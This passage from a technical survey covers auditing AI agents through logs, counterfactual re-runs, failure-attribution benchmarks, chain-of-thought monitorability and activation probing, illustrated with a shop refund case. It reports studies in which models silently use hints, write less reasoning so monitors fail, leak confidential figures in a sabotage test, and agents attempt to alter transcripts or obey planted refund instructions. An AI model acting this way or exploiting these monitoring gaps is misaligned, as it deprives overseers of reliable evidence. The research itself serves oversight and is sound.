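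The tests covered five harnesses and fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes, so omission rates in long commercial runs could be quite different. Agent frameworks commonly lack this safeguard, though. Dai and colleagues had a language model examine the code of sixteen frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework, a finding a second model agreed with.

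### Who should write the log

Who should write the log depends on whom the auditor distrusts. If the agent might interfere with its own log, a separate program on the operator's computer can write it. This is a practical concern, since Brömme notes that investigators documented attempts to alter transcripts in the 2026 Hugging Face incident. In Zhang's system, a small core program outside the agent's control writes the log. This doesn't protect against the computer's owner, who could stop the program and rebuild the log.

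An auditor who doubts the operator needs a record kept by someone else. For model calls, the model provider can keep it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the runs with GPT-5.5, and each was identical to the copy in their ledger. For the shop's refunds, the bank is the natural choice to keep the second record.

A second log is good evidence of completeness only if relevant actions can't bypass it. In the GPT-5.5 runs, each agent could reach the outside world only through the logging software, and no other connection succeeded. Monitoring the model traffic alone isn't enough. In another experiment, the harness wrote a false test result in its log and gave the same result to the model, so it appeared in the traffic too. The ledger's record of finished processes contradicted the false result in all 11 runs where this happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues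 also suggest running the interception software on hardware that can prove which code it is running, so that the auditor relies less on the operator's word.

Another option is to make logging a condition for acting. Certificate Transparency aims to have browsers refuse certificates that aren't in a log, which gives issuers a strong reason to log all of them. The shop's payment service could likewise refuse any refund without a receipt from the log. The drawback is that refunds stop whenever the log is down. NovaFabric is instead designed never to hold up the agent, so it drops or summarises events when its local storage is full. In tests it recorded every expected model call and every call through a common tool protocol, but on average only 65% of the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced, mostly because it doesn't yet capture some kinds.

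To compare two logs, an auditor needs a shared identifier for each action and has to check in both directions. Checking the bank's records against the shop's log reveals refunds that the shop didn't log, and checking the shop's log against the bank's records reveals logged refunds that the bank never made. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's entry has no identifier and the authorisation server has lost its log for that hour. The auditor can't call this a violation, because the server may have authorised the action.

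Sequence numbers make some gaps visible without a second full log. Brömme proposes that a separate gateway number the events, so an auditor who finds numbers 41 and 43 but not 42 knows that an event is missing. If the harness instead numbers entries as it writes them, an event it never writes leaves no gap. An action that never reaches the gateway also leaves no gap, because it never gets a number.

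Schneier and Kelsey also proposed that machines regularly exchange their latest hashes and store them in each other's logs. To hide a change to one log, someone would then also have to change the copies of its hashes in the others. Companies whose agents work together could protect their logs this way with little effort, but the method protects only entries that were recorded.

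## Finding which step caused an outcome

In the refund log, the agent read memory m7, which says that refunds up to 900 euros are approved, and seven seconds later it paid 900 euros. Someone who says that the memory led to the payment could be making any of three claims:

- A preceded B. The agent read m7 before it paid.
- Changing A would change B. Without m7, the agent would make such payments less often.
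- B would not have happened in this case without A. Without m7, the agent would not have paid this refund on this Thursday.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls these levels association, intervention and counterfactual. A log by itself supports only the first, even if it is complete and unaltered. For example, the agent's prompt in two shops might contain both m7 and a record of returned goods worth 900 euros. The first shop's model relies on m7, and the second's relies on the returned goods. Both models write the same text and make the same payment, so the two logs are identical, but deleting m7 would stop the payment only in the first shop.

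An auditor who knows how a component works can infer more than the log records. The filter's threshold is ordinary code, so an auditor can work out that a score of 0.61 would have blocked Thursday's call. It is less clear whether the block would have stopped the payment, since the shop paid Friday's refund despite a similar block. Nobody has a comparable rule for working out what the language model would have done.

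### A pattern that came from the benchmark

Collecting more logs doesn't remove the problem. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) analysed ActBench, a collection of 24,000 recorded runs testing whether planted instructions can make agents act unsafely. They wanted to know which route the successful attacks had taken, and could label it for 266 of the 300 tasks.

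Of 9,199 successful attacks, 84.9% arrived in the responses of online services, and the rest in local files, memory or tool descriptions. This mostly reflects how the benchmark's designers distributed the attacks, since they used the service route in 225 of the 266 tasks, or 84.6%. The attacks succeeded in 58% of runs with the service route and 56% of the others. After adjustment for the type of attack and of unsafe behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% range of 0.63 to 2.02, where 1 means no difference.

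Pakhomov and Nijkamp then looked only at runs where they could find when the agent first encountered the planted text. The order reversed, with 58% for services and 66% for the other routes. But they could find that moment in 97% of the service runs and only 69% of the others, so the missing runs may explain the reversal. They concluded that the data show no effect of the route in either direction. The shop could easily make the same mistake with its own logs. If most of its refunds involve a memory entry, most of its bad refunds will too, even if the entries have no effect.

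### How well readers of logs name the responsible step

Failure attribution means naming the step or component responsible for a bad outcome. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark for it called Who&When, with 184 labelled failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. They define a decisive error with a counterfactual. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, step t is decisive when

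Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

If several steps qualify as the cause, the earliest counts. However, three experts assigned the labels by reading the logs, and the procedure didn't include correcting a step and running the system again. The experts spent 84 hours on the logs and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

Zhang and colleagues had language models read the logs in three ways: all at once, step by step, or by repeatedly picking which half contained the error. The best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step.

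Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, looked into why the step figure was so low. Part of the reason was the prompt. When they numbered the steps and added a reminder of the labelling guidelines, GPT-4o's accuracy on one part of the benchmark rose from 6% to 24%. The labels were a bigger problem. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 cases and found the label uncertain in 14, some of them for more than one reason:

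- In nine cases, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake.
- In five, the agents had failed to coordinate, for instance when one gave an impossible instruction and another responded with an unrelated action.
- In seven, the labelled step contained no clear error.

GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so low scores on Who&When partly reflect doubtful labels.

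Its successor, Who&When Pro, gets its labels by causing the failures. The software replays a recorded run up to a chosen step, adds an instruction that makes the model err there, and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 failures, each with an error inserted at a known step.

Two methods for reading logs appeared in October 2026. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on a language model's internal activations as the model reads a log. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then trace suspicious steps forwards and backwards through that map.

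| Method | Exact step, Who&When | Exact step, Who&When Pro (text) |
|---|---|---|
| ReCast | 45.4% and 33.3% on the two parts | 91.4% |
| DeFA | 52.7% on both parts together | 80.3% on 300 selected runs |

Log readers now find the step labelled as the cause in up to about half of natural failures and in 80–90% of injected ones. Doubtful labels explain some of the gap, but injected errors may also be easier to spot.

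Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this on the 311 Who&When Pro runs from an agent that plays text games. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed before it has found one. A reader should need to see the earlier step, where the agent looked for the book and didn't find it, to recognise the mistake. Yet a simple word-based classifier that scored each step in isolation picked the labelled step in all 311 runs. An even cruder rule, always choosing the last step with recorded reasoning, was right 99.7% of the time because the reasoning stopped at the injected error in 310 runs.

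Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these labels scored 99.7–100%. When they filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning, started at 58.8% and lost only 4.2 points. Xu and Gao didn't test ReCast, but Jin and colleagues trained it on other runs from Who&When Pro, so its 91.4% may come partly from such clues. DeFA wasn't trained on the labels, so its 80.3% is a more credible measure of diagnosis.

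Xu and Gao also compared GPT-4.1 with a word-based classifier on AFTraj, a benchmark with both injected and natural failures. Each scored 50.3% overall. The classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The figure for natural failures is the more relevant one for an operator choosing a tool to read its own logs.

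### Running the agent again with one change

The definition of a decisive error also describes a more direct test, the counterfactual re-run:

1. Restore the state just before the suspected step.
2. Change one thing, such as an action or a memory entry.
3. Let the agent continue k times and count the outcomes.
4. Do the same k times without the change.
5. Compare the two rates.

If Y_j is 1 when the j-th continuation has the outcome in question and 0 otherwise, the estimated effect is

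Δ = (1/k) Σ Y_j(changed) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(unchanged).

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this formula to score diagnoses. Its agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. Each of 13 models received 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and had to name one step in each run and a replacement action for that step. The original agent then continued the run five times after the replacement and five times after its own original action. Replacements from the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% range 40 to 63), but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

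When Canale and Soulis restored the agent at a random step and changed nothing, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. Testing a diagnosis therefore requires a comparison with unchanged runs. Without it, successes that came from rerunning the agent would be attributed to the diagnosis, even if the diagnosis was worthless.

A successful repair shows where a run could still have been saved, which is not necessarily where it first went wrong. In one run, the agent's only failing was a missing or incomplete e-mail to the customer, and two different changes could each repair the run. Nine models rewrote the e-mail at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five without the change. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised successes from none to three out of five. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at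 step 42, which reduced successes from three to none.

The method also works best on failures that recur. Canale and Soulis started with 124 clean failures and kept the 62 that happened reliably enough to test. In 210 attempts with a stronger agent, they found only three failures that recurred in fresh attempts, and none of the three was stable when restarted. An auditor can't choose the case this way. If the agent made a rare mistake, it will succeed in most runs with or without the change, so the auditor will need a very large number of re-runs to find a difference.

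### Testing the refund

To test m7, the shop restores Thursday's state just before the agent read the memory and connects a simulated payment tool so that no money moves. The agent pays in 19 of 20 runs with m7 and in 17 of 20 without it:

- Difference: 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10
- Standard error: √(0.95 × 0.05 / 20 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 20) ≈ 0.094
- 95% range: 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.094, or about −0.08 to 0.28

The range includes both zero and 0.28, so the test doesn't show whether the memory matters. The formula is also rough for samples this small. With 200 runs of each kind and the same rates, the range would be about 0.04 to 0.16, and the shop could say that m7 makes payment more likely.

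That would still be a claim about rates, which doesn't settle whether this Thursday's payment depended on m7. Suppose the true rates are 95% with m7 and 85% without it, and consider 100 Thursdays that differ only in the model's random choices. The agent pays on 95 of them with m7 and on 85 without it. A payment depended on m7 if the agent wouldn't have made it without m7. There are at least 95 − 85 = 10 such payments, and at most 15, because there are only 15 days on which the agent doesn't pay without m7. So between 11% and 16% of the 95 payments depended on m7. At these rates the memory has a real effect, but this Thursday's payment would probably have happened without it.

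The result also depends on what replaces the memory. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four ways of changing an agent's history, which the shop could use as follows:

| Change | In the refund example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the content | m7 now gives the real limit of 200 euros | Whether the false claim mattered |
| Change only the source | The same words, attributed to a manager or to an outside e-mail | Whether the apparent source mattered |
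| Insert neutral text | An irrelevant memory of the same length | Whether the amount of text mattered |
| Insert the suspect text elsewhere | m7 added to a run that never had it | Whether the claim can bring about a payment |

The source of a wrong claim can greatly affect whether a model corrects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models explicitly corrected wrong claims more often when they came from a user, a tool or memory than when identical claims appeared in the model's own reasoning. The difference ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

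Editing the prompt doesn't change anything outside it. If the agent had also raised the limit in the payment system on Monday, removing m7 on Thursday wouldn't undo that. To measure the full effect of the e-mail, the shop would have to restart from Monday.

### When either of two causes would have been enough

Suppose the prompt also contained a note in the customer's file, "900 euros agreed by phone", and that the agent pays whenever it has either text:

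| Texts in the prompt | Share of runs that pay |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| m7 only | 1 |
| Note only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

Removing either m7 or the note alone changes nothing, because the other remains. An auditor who removes only one item at a time would conclude that neither contributed to the payment, although together they fully explain it. The auditor therefore has to test removing items in combination.

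Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, divides responsibility with the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It adds the possible causes one at a time, records how much each addition changes the outcome, and averages over all orders. If v(S) is the payment rate with only the items in S present, then item i gets

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(items before i, plus i) − v(items before i)].

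Whichever of m7 and the note comes first raises the rate from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of ½.

Shah's own example is the reverse case, where the failure happens only if both steps are bad. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible and the effects add up to 2. The Shapley value is again ½ for each step. The same shares can therefore describe a case where the shop must remove both causes and a case where removing one is enough. The full table of rates distinguishes the two cases, so an auditor should report it with the shares.

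The number of combinations doubles with each possible cause added. Ten possible causes give 1,024 combinations, which require 20,480 runs at 20 runs each. Shah keeps the number of runs within a limit by sampling some of the orders at random, which makes the shares less precise.

### Three systems that test causes

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's system, also tests steps one at a time. It keeps everything before a step, has the same model decide that step again, lets the run continue, and repeats this many times. Redoing one step also redoes every later one, so a trivial early step can seem important just because a crucial decision follows it. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still measurably changes the outcome. In one demonstration, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The system identifies the step where the agent decided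 to obey, rather than the later step that called the refund tool.

With too few runs, the range for an important late step may include zero, and an auditor following this rule will pick an earlier step instead. Having the agent decide again also reveals little if it nearly always makes the same choice. In the refund example, the agent would pay again 19 times out of 20, so the auditor has to edit its memory instead, which the system also allows. Shah checked the estimates against small artificial models with known causes. For two steps that jointly caused a failure, the estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91. The demonstrations used simulated tools, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects.

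Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a model propose three small corrections for each step of a failed run. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. This repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. There are several reasons to read that figure cautiously:

- On web-browsing tasks, CausalFlow didn't run the agent again. A model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. In a manual check of 30 repairs on each of two benchmarks, 91% and 86% of the predicted successes were right.
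- The model proposing corrections could see the correct answer to the task. Removing it lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on one browsing benchmark and 6 on the other. An auditor often has no such answer.
- Canale and Soulis point out that CausalFlow reports no comparison with unchanged re-runs.

DoVer, a system built by Ma and colleagues, tests a diagnosis made from the log. It splits a run into separate attempts, edits an instruction or plan at the point of a suspected mistake, and runs the agents three times from there. It counts the diagnosis as confirmed if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit but still make little or no progress.

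Between 29% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive, depending on the set of tasks, often because the agents didn't or couldn't follow the edited instruction. In one case, DoVer's edited instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

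DoVer compares its new runs with the single original failure. If unchanged re-runs succeeded 27.7% of the time, as in the experiment by Canale and Soulis, about 19% of useless edits would still have at least two successes in three runs. DoVer's tasks are different, so the true share may be much lower, but measuring it would require unchanged re-runs.

### Why a replay can differ from the original

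Ma and colleagues couldn't use the failure logs published with Who&When for their re-runs, because messages alone weren't enough to restore the agents' state. They had to run the tasks again and save a checkpoint at every step. Even with good checkpoints, a re-run can differ from the original for several reasons:

- A language model usually chooses each token at random from a list of likely ones.
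- Servers process several users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can give slightly different results. A tiny difference can tip the choice between two tokens, even with random sampling switched off. Shah cites a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab on this effect.
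- Tools return different results as web pages, stock levels and accounts change.
- Some actions are irreversible. The shop can't pay a customer 40 times to test a theory, so it needs a simulated payment tool, which may behave differently from the real one.
- Providers retire models. A re-run with a newer model shows what the newer model would do.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to reproduce calls to a model hosted by another company. They sent identical requests with the same seed, the number meant to fix the random choices, but none of the four pairs of calls they could compare had matching answers. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs are a very small sample, and the company's software may have ignored the seed.

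ActiveGraph rebuilds a run from saved model responses, but this solves only part of the problem. When an auditor removes m7, the changed prompt has no saved response, so a model has to answer it live.

Comparing rates, as in the refund example, only requires restored runs to behave like the original system on average, not to repeat it exactly. A claim about the precise course of one run requires a closer match, and the usual check of a restored state can be misleading.

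Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states in a simulated environment where tool calls failed at random, at a rate of either 5% or 20%. A fixed script replaced the model, so the model couldn't cause any differences between runs. They confirmed by hash that each restored copy was identical to the original. Even so, the restored run diverged from the live one in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 of the 24 at the 20% rate. They would expect about as many divergences if the two runs used unrelated random numbers.

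The snapshot lacked one piece of information, the program's position in the sequence of random numbers that the seed determines. The restored program had the right seed but started the sequence from the beginning, so different tool calls failed than in the live run. When the researchers saved the position as well, all 24 restored runs matched the live ones at both failure rates.

Five copies of each snapshot agreed in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed the fault. Comparing final results would also have missed it, because the script repeated failed calls until they worked and always got the same grade. A model might try something else after a failed call, but the experiment didn't measure how often that changes the outcome.

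In a second environment, the researchers restored a database by copying its files back, but the program ignored them and kept using the version in its working memory. The program gave no error message, and the researchers found the problem only by comparing hashes. But hashes, like logs, have gaps, and they can't detect anything the snapshot never contained.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames a failure on an agent's history should test this by changing the history, and also report how closely an unedited restored run matches the original. None of the earlier methods they reviewed comes with a measured figure for this match. If both groups in the refund test start from the same faulty snapshot, the comparison is still fair, but it may not apply to what happened on Thursday.

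### When reading the log is enough

Developers can reasonably object that they fix agents every day just by reading logs. Deng and colleagues provide evidence that this works. They fed DeFA's diagnoses, which were based only on logs, into a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for later ones. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own analysis. Fixing a failure may not require finding its cause. On Python programming tasks, having the model criticise and rewrite its answer repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow.

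The objection is right for repairs that someone can test afterwards. A developer who changes the instructions and reruns the tests is carrying out an intervention, and the results show whether the change helped. They don't show that the diagnosis was correct, but the developer may not need to know that. The rewriting method did much worse where answers were harder to check, repairing 16.7% and 3.8% of failures on the two browsing benchmarks.

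An auditor often has to answer a question that no later test will settle, such as who should bear the cost of a payment. The shop could require a manager to confirm every refund above 500 euros, which should make a repeat less likely whether or not m7 caused the payment. But if the shop wants the supplier of its memory software to repay the 900 euros, it has to show that the memory caused the payment, and the comparison of 19 payments with 17 isn't enough to show that.

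## Recording reasoning text and activations, and testing whether they drive behaviour

Twenty re-runs with memory m7 and twenty without it couldn't show whether the memory made the agent pay. Two other records seem to offer a more direct answer. An auditor could search the model's reasoning text for a mention of m7, and its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) for signs that the model was using the memory.

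### Why reasoning text can be informative

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of computing steps in a row for each token it writes. To solve a problem that needs a longer chain of steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, therefore treats reasoning text (also called "chain of thought", or CoT) as a scratchpad in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A scratchpad can leave out some of what the model did and still be useful, as long as it contains the steps the model couldn't do without it.

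Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, once with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to A much more often than to other options, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint. Anthropic ran these experiments in 2025 and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. The test has since become harder to run, because it only works when a model uses the hint. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on ...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Opus 4 uses such clues "substantially less frequently" than earlier models.

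Models use hints without mentioning them mainly when the hints are simple. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* repeated an earlier comparison on newer models. Simple hints raised the rate at which models silently gave the hinted answer by 3 percentage points (gpt-oss-120b) to 38 points (GPT-5.5) over the no-hint baseline. When models first had to decode the hint, the largest rise was 5 points, and models that used the hint wrote out the decoding. The rise may be smaller partly because some models couldn't decode these hints. *Unspoken Hints* found the same pattern with mathematical hints, where models often mentioned an equation but silently adopted a bare answer.

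In the refund case, reading "refunds up to 900 euros approved" and acting on it takes hardly any computation, so m7 is the kind of influence that reasoning text tends to omit.

### Influences that the text leaves out

Reasoning text is unfaithful when it doesn't reflect the computation behind the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen, each of which requires its own test.

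| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes a plausible justification | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the text acknowledges it |
| Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words don't reflect what it computes | Change or remove parts of the text, and check whether performance drops as expected |
| The exact wording carries hidden content | Paraphrase the text, and check whether performance drops |

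One hopeful argument is that only the first problem is common, and that it disappears when a task is too hard to solve without reasoning text. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this. They gave models difficult classification tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, and removed one attribute at a time from the prompt. If p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the attribute and p₀ the rate without it, then at least

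R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers depended on the attribute. The same calculation gave the lower bound of 11% (10.5% before rounding) for the refund payments that depended on m7. The researchers then divided the share of reasoning texts that mention the influence by R, with a maximum score of 1. If the agent's reasoning text named m7 as a reason in 2% of the payments, the score would be 0.02 / 0.105, or about 0.19.

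To rule out ready-made answers, Bürger and colleagues looked separately at cases where the model was right less than 1% of the time when it had to answer directly. In these cases on the medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the reasoning text. A model may need the text for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values, but take the patient's sex into account in a single step that isn't written down.

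The experiments used four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. The scores cover only cases where the attribute changed the rate of target answers by more than 8 percentage points. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning text to become reliable when the model needs many consecutive steps to handle the influence itself, which fits the results with complex hints. They stress that their method can't identify which individual answers depended on the attribute.

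*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling such omissions unfaithful. Any short text has to leave out most of a large parallel computation, so a missing hint may show only that the text is incomplete. This is a fair defence of what the text does contain, which may be accurate, but it doesn't help an auditor who is asking about a factor the text omits.

### Newer models write less

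Researchers measure two properties that are easy to confuse. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by whether the text helps a second model predict the first model's answers to slightly different questions. It measures monitorability by whether a monitor, a model that reads the text, can detect that something influenced the answer. The monitorability score is

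g-mean² = (share of true cases detected) × (share of other cases correctly cleared).

A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0.

By this measure, reasoning text has recently become less dependable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors reading only reasoning text scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most text lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing, so the monitors lacked the evidence they needed. In two of the tests, monitors still scored lower on Astra when both models' texts were long and equal in length. In those tests, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning text contained a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change.

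Monitors that read only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Some of this gain reflected a real improvement, since Astra's answers more often cited the influence. In one sabotage test, however, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them more clumsily.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition mathematics without reasoning text. Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for Sol, meaning that it solved problems that take people 30.9 minutes about half the time. The institute cautions that this figure may be inflated if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. The result still weakens the argument that hard tasks leave readable traces, because fewer tasks are now hard enough to require written reasoning. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning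 text in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Davies and Bearman point out that a model that can control its reasoning text won't necessarily use that ability to mislead.

Even with the complete reasoning text, a reviewer can miss errors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three OpenAI models judge security analyses written by three other models. The judges received the code, the reasoning text, the final answer and the correct answer. On the smallest model's analyses, their majority verdict was exactly right 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across the analyses by all three writing models, the judges labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

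In one case, a model argued that a program would set aside too little space for a text because a null character in the middle would stop the length count early. All the judges accepted this argument. But the functions that copy the text stop at the same null character, so nothing overflows. A human expert with the same material found the error.

### Preserving the raw text

Reasoning text is imperfect, but auditors have good reasons to want it kept. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read it did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. Davies and Bearman warn that this advantage could disappear gradually and without any outward sign. For instance, if developers penalise certain content in reasoning text during training, models may learn to omit that content without changing their behaviour. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access to raw reasoning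 text and to publish four measurements: how readable it is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour monitors miss, and how much monitors gain from reading it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published some of this, but none has published all of it.

Publication alone may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning. OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability and released the model anyway.

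Many customers never receive the raw reasoning text, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Some providers supply a summary instead. Li and colleagues note that a summary can drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. In the UK institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing from long simulated cyber operations.

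A log therefore needs a field that marks each piece of reasoning text as raw, summarised or unavailable. An identifier for the model call would let an auditor ask the provider for the original, if the provider has kept it. Such access has some precedent. Davies and Bearman report that developers shared raw reasoning text with METR under agreed terms for a pilot risk assessment.

### How much space activations take

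Activations don't depend on what the model chooses to write, so recording all of them may seem the obvious solution. Take a model with 80 layers that produces 8,192 values per layer for each token, at 2 bytes per value:

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes per token.

Storing the activations for a million tokens would take about 1.3 terabytes. A token of English text takes around four bytes, so the activations need roughly 300,000 times as much space as the text. This counts only one vector, or list of values, per layer. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reads activations at two points in each layer, and storing both would double the total.

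An operator can keep something smaller instead:

- **Probe outputs.** A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and produces a score. One hundred scores per token, at 2 bytes each, take up 200 megabytes per million tokens. The drawback is that an auditor can't use them to ask about anything for which nobody had built a probe.
- **Selected features.** A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers associate with a concept. The operator can log the strongest few for each token, but the record is only as good as the researchers' labels.
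- **The inputs and the weights.** The same model produces practically the same activations whenever it reads the same tokens, apart from small rounding differences. An auditor can therefore recompute them from the exact text, including the raw reasoning text, if the provider still has that version of the model.

Recomputing activations is usually the best choice because it doesn't limit what investigators can examine later. But it can give the wrong activations if the server was using an old cache that still reflected deleted text. In Zhang and Yang's experiments, recomputing from the cleaned transcript would produce the activations of a model that had never read the attacker's address.

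### Why successful decoding doesn't show use

To build a probe, researchers collect activations from many texts and label each one, for example 1 if the text contains a false claim and 0 if it doesn't. They then fit a formula such as

s = w · x + b,

where x is the activation vector and w and b are numbers chosen so that the score s is high for the first group and low for the second. Like any other score, s needs calibrating before an auditor can read it as a probability.

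Zheng and colleagues trained probes to find the step responsible for an agent's failure in the Who&When benchmark. For the small model Qwen 7B, the best prompting method found the labelled step in 14.3% of one set of cases, while a probe on the model's activations found it in 47.6%. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

The evidence doesn't fully support that name. Unlike the prompted model, the probe was trained on labelled examples from the benchmark, so part of the gap between them may come from regularities in the benchmark. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on the text alone, which would have helped to show how much. If the interpretation is right, though, the result is a clear example of a model whose activations contain an answer that its output doesn't use. Zheng and colleagues also strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to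 locate the step and those that write the answer, which raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2%.

Li and colleagues compared probes with text classifiers. They fed a model's own security analyses back into it and trained probes on its activations to detect whether an analysis contained certain steps, such as tracing how data flows through a program. The probes had an AUC between 0.84 and 0.98. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random text with the step above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) Classifiers that read only the words did about as well. The activations contained the information at least partly because the model had just read it.

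The same problem would arise with the refund. A probe might detect that m7 came from an unendorsed e-mail. If the prompt contains the label "unendorsed", the activations will probably reflect it, whether or not the label affects the payment.

Testing whether a model uses the information in its activations requires changing them. Li and colleagues removed most of the information along one probe's direction by replacing that component with its average value. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same with five random directions changed it in 5 to 11 cases, so much of the effect came simply from disturbing the model. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In its reasoning text, the model had originally identified a vulnerability in 27 cases. The change removed that step in 13 of them, a somewhat clearer effect (p =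 0.034).

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching is a more specific test. It copies activations from one run into another, where re-runs of whole episodes change the prompt or an action. To find out where m7 affects the payment decision, a researcher with the model's weights could proceed as follows:

1. Write two prompts of equal length that differ only in the memory. In prompt A, m7 gives the limit as 900 euros, and in prompt B as 200 euros.
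2. Run the model on A and save its activations.
3. Run it on B, and note the probability that it starts a 900-euro payment.
4. Run it on B again, but at one layer and one token, replace the activations with those saved from A. Let the model compute the rest as usual.
5. Measure how far the probability has moved towards its value in A.
6. Repeat this for other layers and tokens.

The effect of one patch is

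(p_patched − p_B) / (p_A − p_B).

Suppose the probability of paying is 0.95 with prompt A, 0.05 with prompt B, and 0.77 with prompt B after the patch. The patch restores 0.72 of the 0.90 difference, or 80%, so the patched activations carry information about the limit that the decision depends on. A probe could have shown that the information was there, but not that it affected the decision.

Removing activations can give a misleading result if the network has a backup pathway that takes over, just as m7 and the note about a telephone agreement could each stand in for the other.

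*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) showed that testing parts one at a time can be badly misleading, even in a tiny network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing one neuron with all its connections had little effect on the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. When Fakhar and Hilgetag removed parts in many combinations and calculated Shapley values, the same neuron ranked as the most important.

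Patching activations from A into B can also create a combination that never occurs in normal use and that the model may never have encountered in training. Its response may then reveal little about what happened on Thursday. Random directions changed up to 11 of 59 verdicts, which is a reason to take this risk seriously. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing very similar prompts and by also testing random or unrelated patches.

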